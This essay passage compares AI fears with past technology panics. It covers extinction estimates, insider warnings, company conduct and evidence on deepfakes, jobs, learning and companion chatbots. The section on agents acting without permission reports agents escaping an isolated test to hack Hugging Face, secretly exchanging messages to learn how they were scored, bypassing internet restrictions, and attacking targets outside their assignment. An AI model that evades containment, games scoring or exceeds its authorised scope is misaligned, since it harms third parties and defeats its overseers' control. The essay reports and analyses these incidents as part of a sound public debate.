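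But the rule assumes that each case has the same unknown chance of being harmful. If the 20 alarms were about coffee, typewriters and radio thrillers, there is little reason to think that AI shares their chance. The sceptic could count only extinction fears that turned out to be false, such as those about the LHC and grey goo, but with two harmless cases the rule gives AI a 25 percent chance of being harmful. That isn't a serious estimate either, because with so few cases the answer comes mostly from the imaginary ones that the rule adds.

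The rule also uses only the number of past cases. For someone who has dropped 20 pencils, it gives a 4.5 percent chance that the next one will end the world. We know the real chance is far lower because we know how pencils work. The illustration therefore shows that 20 harmless alarms can't bring the estimate close to zero unless we also know something about AI. It doesn't establish that AI has a 4.5 percent chance of killing everyone.

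### Objections

A sceptic can reply that making a claim more extreme doesn't make it more likely. Anyone can raise the stakes of a prediction by adding more deaths, and if high stakes alone deserved attention, we would have to listen to everyone who predicted the end of the world. Ord and his colleagues considered a version of this objection, that their method might forbid people to drop a pencil. They answered that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

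This answer limits what people who fear extinction can claim. High stakes are a reason to examine a proposed mechanism carefully, but the mechanism has to be plausible before multiplying its probability by the stakes means anything. Physicists found the strangelet mechanism plausible enough to write reports about it. Whether the mechanisms proposed for AI are plausible depends on arguments about goals, abilities and control, which the history of panics can't settle.

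Andreessen's complaint that warnings of extinction are hard to falsify is also partly right, especially when the forecaster gives no date. But researchers can test the steps that would lead to the disaster. Measurements at the RHIC helped physicists judge whether the LHC could make strangelets. Some forecasters also give a date. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in early 2025 that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say her side had cried wolf. Her deadline can be used to check whether such AI arrives on time, but not whether it would be dangerous.

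Alarm can also discourage people from acting. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom*, a higher risk of extinction makes people care less about the future, so they have less reason to protect it. The model can't show whether real people behave this way. Harper similarly argues from history that people who are certain of catastrophe feel excused from preventing it. This is a reason to avoid such certainty, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

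Arguments that AI is different because it could kill everyone do not support ordinary social fears about it. A parent who thinks chatbots will stop children from learning to write is making the kind of claim that earlier critics made about comics and television. The children will survive, so researchers can test them and schools can change their rules. The record of past panics therefore remains relevant to such fears, despite the faults in how people have collected it.

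Sceptics can still reply that a catastrophe might be slow. If AI systems took over decisions one at a time over decades, people could notice the harm and correct it, as they did with railway brakes, and the argument that there is no second try would be much weaker. When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis his worries about robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

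Getting used to a change doesn't make it safe. Joy was troubled by a passage that he later learned was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people could lose control to machines without deliberately handing it over. They would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. A slow catastrophe would give people time, but they might not use it because each step would look like an improvement. American officials likewise took decades to act on leaded petrol. Anyone who expects to correct a slow catastrophe should be able to say who is checking whether people can still run hospitals, payments and power grids without the machines.

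## Warnings from the people who build the technology

People who think AI is a special case cite both the stakes and the source of the warnings. A scribe warned Venice about printing, a psychiatrist warned parents about comics, and Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his competitor sold. With AI, many of the warnings come from people who designed the systems or run the companies that sell them. The argument is that manufacturers seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own products, so we should take these warnings more seriously than the old ones.

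The contrast is real, but insiders have raised alarms before, and they seem to have been right in some cases and too worried in others. Wiener and Joy both worked on the kind of technology they warned about. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck told the American government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race, and one followed. In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. No outbreak followed, and the rules had mostly been relaxed by the early 1980s. James Watson, one of the eleven, came to regret signing.

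### Statements, surveys and letters

According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind joined Hinton and Bengio in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much wider set of AI researchers. Its newest survey had 1,580 respondents, and 1,489 of them answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent. In 2023 the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean barely moved, and because people usually give round numbers,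 a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that have alarmed people this year.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded to its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took the doomers' point of view. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods.

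By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers raised existential risk. Both findings could be accurate, because a researcher may say 10 percent when asked for a number but worry mostly about bias or misuse. A larger group in the British survey worried about controlling advanced AI. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

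On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 signers withheld their names.

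The warnings drew public attention in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)).

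Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He called for slower development and for outside evaluators to examine the models, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Altman said he agreed.

The most careful of these warnings is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a September paper whose co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. It examines whether AI systems that do AI research could set off the explosion Good described in the 1960s. Better systems amount to a larger research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. The paper expresses this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

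Estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited. Progress could also be slowed by the computing power needed for experiments, which may not grow fast enough, and by training runs, which can take three months or more. They describe extinction as the most extreme outcome that could follow if people lost control of such systems. Chan and colleagues are much more cautious than Coxon was in his resignation post, although two of them hold senior jobs at the companies he was criticising.

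### Experts who disagree

Three of the best-known dissenters are also AI experts, and two of them have helped to build the technology. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, but he rejects the warning that the other two are giving. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still holds this view. He also argues that people wish to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, not because they are intelligent, and that engineers need not build this wish into a machine. He compares AI with the turbojet, which can go wrong in thousands of ways but which engineers made extremely reliable before airlines depended on it.

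The turbojet comparison holds only if engineers can fully test the machine before it can do serious damage. They could do that with jet engines, but the two sides disagree about whether they can do it with AI. The argument about dominance is strong against the idea that a clever machine would naturally want power, but it doesn't answer Wiener's worry about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal.

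Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks language models imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably outside them. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that in September he disputed the claim that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached human-level general intelligence. Models have improved greatly since Marcus wrote in 2022 that their underlying method was "hitting a wall", but Chan and colleagues agree that AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Marcus has also argued that extinction is unlikely because people are numerous, genetically varied and spread over the whole planet. He still fears misuse and accidents well short of extinction, and in March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

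Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In December 2023 he described an attempt to make GPT-4 "kill us all". He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause them. GPT-4 never used the command and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. This was a reasonable test of the crudest version of the fear, but it is weaker evidence about systems that work for hours without supervision, which did not exist in a useful form at the time.

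Other specialists complain that the predictions are too vague. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compared making a deadly virus to assembling Lego without instructions. He said that one misplaced piece makes the structure collapse, and that drug design would be easy if this weren't so. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick one of them into doing the work.

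### Inside knowledge

The people who build AI may be alarmed because they know more about it than the rest of us. They test models before anyone else sees them, and Chan and colleagues say much of the evidence about an intelligence explosion will exist only inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026, which nobody outside the company could have measured.

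However, knowing how a model was trained doesn't tell an engineer how a pandemic would spread or how governments would respond. Insiders' estimates of the danger also range from just over 10 percent to 70 percent, which is another reason for caution. Even with different time limits and assumptions, we would not expect so wide a range if the estimates were based on the same measurements.

Inside knowledge should also make people in companies more worried than people in universities. Responsible AI UK found that the 3 percent figure was about the same in both groups, but this is a weak test because most industry researchers don't work on the most advanced models.

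### Self-interest

Luccioni and LaCroix explain the makers' warnings differently. A company that says its product could destroy civilisation also implies that the product is immensely powerful, which may appeal to investors. The company can then ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that it can build the dangerous technology before China does. Like Andreessen, Luccioni and LaCroix add that costly safety rules may benefit large companies. They also argue that when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, talk of "rogue" AI made a corporate security failure look like a strange quirk of the machine.

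Other people have made similar accusations. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source software. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (Connolly, 2024) suggests the term "AI crisis theatre" for executives announcing catastrophic risks while they go on selling the technology. A Quartz writer said that a January 2026 essay by Amodei about AI's dangers read partly as "a positioning statement". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the July letter (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

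Luccioni and LaCroix give no direct evidence that the extinction scenarios are wrong. Their claim about motives is easier to test. If the warnings are only marketing, companies should stop heeding them when it starts to cost money. We can check this against what they did in 2026:

- In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
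- Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- In September OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved the use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India.
- Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

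These acts were expensive, and a company is unlikely to shelve its newest product just to advertise it. They are good evidence that the companies have trouble controlling their models, but weaker evidence that executives believe AI could cause human extinction, because a company whose agents had broken into another company would have legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem anyway.

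The companies kept racing over the same months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it the first model to reach the highest level of cyber danger in the company's own rules. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. In the essay, he proposed outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and global cooperation, but the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

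The companies defend themselves by saying they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies both think the race is dangerous and only one stops, the other takes its customers and the danger hardly falls. Each therefore keeps going, although both would rather that both stopped. The signers of the July letter said that no single company could afford to slow down by itself. If they are right, a company can sincerely fear the race and still take part in it. SMARTmania reports that Irving thinks companies exaggerate the problem and could stop on their own.

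A company's call for regulation doesn't show whether its fears are sincere either, since a cynical company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would make the same call. Accepting a binding limit that hurt its own business would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

Marketing is a much weaker explanation for warnings from people who aren't selling anything. Coxon gave up his job. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the risks, and Bengio works at a university. Most of the 1,134 signers are employees, though many may hold shares that would lose value if development slowed. When an interviewer asked Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind whether the warnings were marketing, she said people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

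### A shared subculture

Connolly mentions a third possibility, that the alarm comes from ideas popular in Silicon Valley. Two of these are effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible by careful reasoning, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among our most important duties. People who hold these views have worried about extinction from AI for many years. Some joined AI companies because of that worry, so we can't assume their alarm comes from what they have seen there.

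Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, made news this autumn with interviews of twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. It found them through its own contacts, and it admits that safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk at 10 percent or more, said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. An interviewer who asks safety researchers about danger will naturally hear a lot about it. Similarly, when researchers polled the audience before a Harvard event on AI and extinction, the median estimate fell between 40 and 60 percent.

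Some evidence suggests that the warnings don't come only from one social circle. Hinton spent his career outside the movement and thought machines cleverer than people were decades away until he changed his mind in 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worried about AI for years, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If his view came only from his social circle, it would be odd for it to change this year. But people in one circle can also become more frightened together by reading the same reports. The AI Impacts surveys reach far beyond that circle, and their respondents give lower estimates of the risk than its members do.

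### How much a maker's warning is worth

In the earlier example about the Pessimists Archive, an alarm from anybody moved the chance of danger only from 10 to about 14 percent. Makers have more reason to keep quiet. Suppose that many of a technology's leading makers raise an alarm in 30 percent of dangerous cases and in only 3 percent of harmless ones:

| | Makers raise an alarm | Makers don't | Total |
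|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harmless | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

In this example, 30 of the 57 technologies whose makers raise an alarm are dangerous, or about 53 percent. The warning is strong evidence because makers are ten times as likely to give it when the danger is real. But they stay silent about 70 of the 100 dangerous technologies, as the makers of leaded petrol did about theirs.

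Nobody has measured these rates. Joy, Franck's committee and Berg's group are too few cases to estimate them from, and we remember them partly because they were unusual. Sceptics would dispute the 3 percent figure in particular. If alarm attracts investors, or if an industry recruits people who were already afraid, makers will warn about harmless technologies more often than that. If they warned about 15 percent of harmless technologies, there would be warnings about 135 harmless technologies and 30 dangerous ones, and the chance of danger after a warning would be about 18 percent. If they warned about harmless and dangerous technologies at the same rate, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

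Shared incentives also limit what we can learn from the number of people who sign a warning. Two independent warnings of the kind in the table would raise the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 92 percent. But if the second person has the same employer, friends and information, the second signature adds little, and a thousand signatures may be no stronger evidence than a few independent opinions. The example also leaves out the experts who disagree. A technology that frightens Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun or Ng is probably less alarming than one that frightens all four.

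In the table, "dangerous" includes technologies like cars and leaded petrol, so the starting probability for extinction must be much lower. If someone thinks that one technology in a thousand could kill everyone, a warning that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't raises the probability to about 1 percent. Someone who starts at one in a million ends at about one in 100,000. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the makers' warnings are as evidence and still disagree about whether to be afraid.

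## How near-term fears about AI have turned out so far

Nobody can yet check the warnings about extinction, but some other fears about AI are now four years old, and researchers have begun to measure what happened. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, studied 55 articles touching on ChatGPT and education that *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* published by 20 May 2023. The fear of job losses appeared in 18 of them, and a theme that combined vulnerability, fear and existential risk appeared in 19. If alarm about AI follows the pattern of past technology panics, most of the early fears should look exaggerated by now, and some do.

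### Election deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information.

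In July 2024, Anslow's Daily Beast article *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy* called the effect of deepfakes on that year's elections an "awkward anti-climax". Taiwan, India, Britain and France had voted without serious disruption. The best-known incident was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A Democratic operative arranged it, supposedly to draw attention to the danger, and election officials reported the highest turnout in years. Anslow asked why, if fake media could swing elections, spy agencies had not already done so with Photoshop and trained impersonators.

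He wrote before the American presidential election, but later studies mostly supported his view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined uses of AI in the 2024 elections that *Wired* had collected from around the world. They report that 39 of the 78 were not meant to deceive anyone. In one of these, a candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

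Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, thought it was too early to dismiss fears about that impact. They tried to build an archive of AI use in American campaigns but found only 71 examples, partly because nobody could search the platforms' advertising libraries for AI labels. The data are poor, as they say, but a deepfake that swung a national election would have had to reach a great many people while journalists were looking for one, so it would probably have been noticed. The missing data are a bigger problem for judging AI's effect on local races.

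There are two explanations for the quiet year. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review by the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, argues that mass persuasion is hard whoever does it. It cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that people who made political content with AI made their use of it obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. If the year was quiet because of this restraint, that could change as soon as people stop holding back.

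The restraint ended in the 2026 midterms, when spending on AI-generated political ads in the United States rose to more than $187 million, from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Two weeks before the vote, Axios published *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). One ad showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Both men won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. US intelligence agencies also found foreign efforts to influence voters, but these appeared minimal.

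The election result is weak evidence of the ads' effect, though. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Such ads have also fooled some voters. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) describes one that showed a North Carolina candidate, who is also a yoga teacher, twisted into impossible poses. Although the ad was labelled as AI, her supporters asked her how her opponent had got into her studio and why she had agreed to the filming.

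The forecast that deepfakes would decide elections has so far proved overblown. It is still unclear whether they make people doubt genuine evidence. In 2024 some Republicans claimed that a real phone call from Biden to Kamala Harris was AI-generated, relying on an unreliable deepfake detector. When the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Anslow argues that alarm about deepfakes undermines trust more than deepfakes do. Both could contribute, and nobody has separated their effects.

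### Persuasion

The election ads were videos that people watched or ignored, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections one at a time. The evidence on chatbots now weakens the sceptics' case.

In 2025 Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with chatbots could change minds, but saw no sign that chatbots were more effective than the best existing messages. They were also reassured by early evidence that chatbots persuade by giving facts. Later that year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, who discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

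In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed, but the donations make it harder to dismiss the effect as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

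The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, but outside the laboratory a persuader first has to get someone to talk. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports that chatbots answered most questions about how to vote accurately about 92 to 95 percent of the time. The fear that AI could out-argue people has come true, but we don't know whether anyone has used this ability to change the result of a vote.

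### Jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. A year has now passed without mass unemployment, and the five-year period ends in 2030.

The strongest evidence for alarm comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, and rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In August 2025 they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. Their update a year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap at 19 percent. Employers can open such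 a gap just by hiring fewer beginners while other occupations grow, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs.

Also in 2022, American interest rates rose sharply, technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree, and a change in tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. The gap also began to open before most firms were using AI for much. The Stanford team responds that they compared workers within the same firm, so a shock that hit the whole firm equally can't explain the gap, and that older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. This is a good answer to the point about interest rates, but a weaker one to anything that affects only beginners, such as a firm having taken on too many trainees in 2021.

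Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates. The two findings can both be right. For example, if a fifth of graduates wanted the most exposed jobs, a fifth of those jobs disappeared, and nine in ten of the people who missed out found other work, unemployment among graduates would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a survey. These figures are invented, but the loss of telephone operators' jobs likewise barely showed in employment among young women as a whole.

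The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent on pay or hours. But the data end in 2024, and Danish employers might have found it easier to hire fewer people than to cut anyone's pay.

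The fear of mass unemployment has not come true so far, though most of the time Amodei allowed for his prediction has yet to pass. It is still unclear whether AI will keep young people from starting office careers. The gap has widened over the past year, which supports this narrower fear because the effects of the 2022 shocks should be fading by now.

### Learning and thinking

Within days of ChatGPT's release, *The Atlantic* published an essay headlined "The College Essay Is Dead". New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices in January 2023, partly because of concern about its effect on learning. In May the head of the school system lifted the ban and blamed it on "knee-jerk fear".

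One experiment suggests that the fear was reasonable and the ban was too blunt. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints written with teachers, and the rest had only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48 percent, but when they took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than the pupils who had used only books. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 percent, but pupils who had used it did only about as well on the exam as those with books, so even a well-designed tutor made pupils look as if they had learned more than they had.

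A widely reported study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Those who used a chatbot showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most could not quote from the essays they had just submitted. Kallel and El Louadi consider the study weak evidence. It had 54 participants, only 18 of whom returned for the final session, and neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connectivity means worse thinking, since it may mean only that the task was easier.

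There is also a worry about knowledge that people share. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other in public, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have modelled how such a decline could feed on itself. In a simplified version by Kallel and El Louadi, a society's stock of general knowledge changes each period according to

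G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

where G is the present stock, δ is the share that people forget or that goes out of date, e is the effort people put into working things out, and λ is how much of that effort adds to what everyone knows. The stock settles where losses equal additions, at G = λe/δ, so if people make half as much effort, the stock eventually falls by half. It can fall further, because people who know less in general get less out of working on a particular problem and may stop trying.

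The model predicts a collapse in human knowledge only if people cut their effort sharply when AI gives them good answers, and nobody has measured how sharply they do. Programmers may also have moved their questions to private chats, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems that they then wrote about in public. Newspapers and social media users have nevertheless described the model's result as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

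In the best experiment so far, the short-term fear was borne out for students who used a chatbot to get answers. Whether people will lose abilities permanently is still unknown. If they do, people will probably argue over whether the loss matters, as they have about writing and memory.

### Loneliness and self-harm

People often confuse the fear that companion chatbots will replace friends and partners with the fear that they will endanger users who are already in distress.

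Findings on whether chatbots make people lonelier are mixed but mostly undramatic. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, over periods of up to a week. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent more time on it each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers assigned people at random to different kinds of conversation, but not to how long they talked, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. For the general user, the fear looks exaggerated so far, which agrees with the study that Luccioni and LaCroix cite, but four weeks is too short to show how chatbots affect friendships over time.

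The second fear has led to lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product.

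The chat records in these cases show that safeguards can fail with a child in crisis. But a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and a few cases can't show how common the harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure whether those conversations helped or harmed them. About 5 percent of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users.

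To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to chatbots, or compare chatbot versions with different safeguards. Companies could compare versions using data they already have. So far, the fear has been borne out in individual cases, but the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence is already stronger than it was for Goethe's *Werther*, because investigators can read what the chatbot wrote.

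### Agents acting without permission

In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, about systems that pursue goals in ways their makers never intended. Two weeks later, Andreessen compared AI with a toaster. AI at the time could barely act alone. Testers who tried GPT-4 before its release that March found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help.

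Since then companies have built agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills that was supposed to keep them in an isolated environment. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test scored them. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company, but that aim makes sense for systems trained to get high scores, like the boat that circled the lagoon for points.

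Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, though people did stop them.

There were other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access to ask an outside chatbot questions.

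The British government's AI Security Institute placed models in a simulated network and counted how often they attacked targets outside their assignment by tampering with software that others relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6.3 percent. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the public version should behave better. But in this test the newer model overstepped more than four times as often, and a trend like that would suggest Wiener's warning was early rather than wrong.

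The fear that agents would act without authorisation has come true. Sceptics can fairly blame the companies, which had told most of these agents to hack something and would have prevented the incidents by isolating them better. But the incidents still show that software can do harm nobody asked for. Whether people will become unable to stop such agents is an open question, since people stopped every agent in the disclosed cases.

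### Obvious fears and far-fetched ones

In 2023, deepfakes in elections seemed an obvious danger, while many people dismissed the fear of machines escaping human control as science fiction. So far, the fear about deepfakes has been the least accurate in this group, and the fear about losing control has been more accurate than its critics expected. Some fairly obvious fears did better than the one about deepfakes, since those about cheating with chatbots and harm to vulnerable teenagers both came partly true. But the overall record suggests that how plausible a fear sounds at first is a weak guide to how it will turn out.

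The record so far may also show where forecasters go wrong. People who feared deepfakes were right that AI could make convincing fakes, but they assumed that voters would see them and change their minds. People who laughed at fears of rogue AI knew what chatbots could do in 2023 and assumed that AI would stay at that level.

Four years is also a short time. Power looms were still rare in Britain in 1813, and someone looking at the weaving trade four years later could reasonably have concluded that the machines hardly mattered. Chemists took more than forty years to discover what CFCs could do to the ozone layer. Early alarms can also mislead. Studies of violent video games found only weak effects once researchers had fixed their methods in advance.

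The effects of AI are also hard to measure because the technology keeps changing. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and the Danish records end before companies had useful AI agents.

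## Calling a concern a panic as a move in argument

Researchers are still measuring what AI has done to jobs, schools and elections, but many people in the debate already call the fear a panic and then talk mainly about the people who are afraid.

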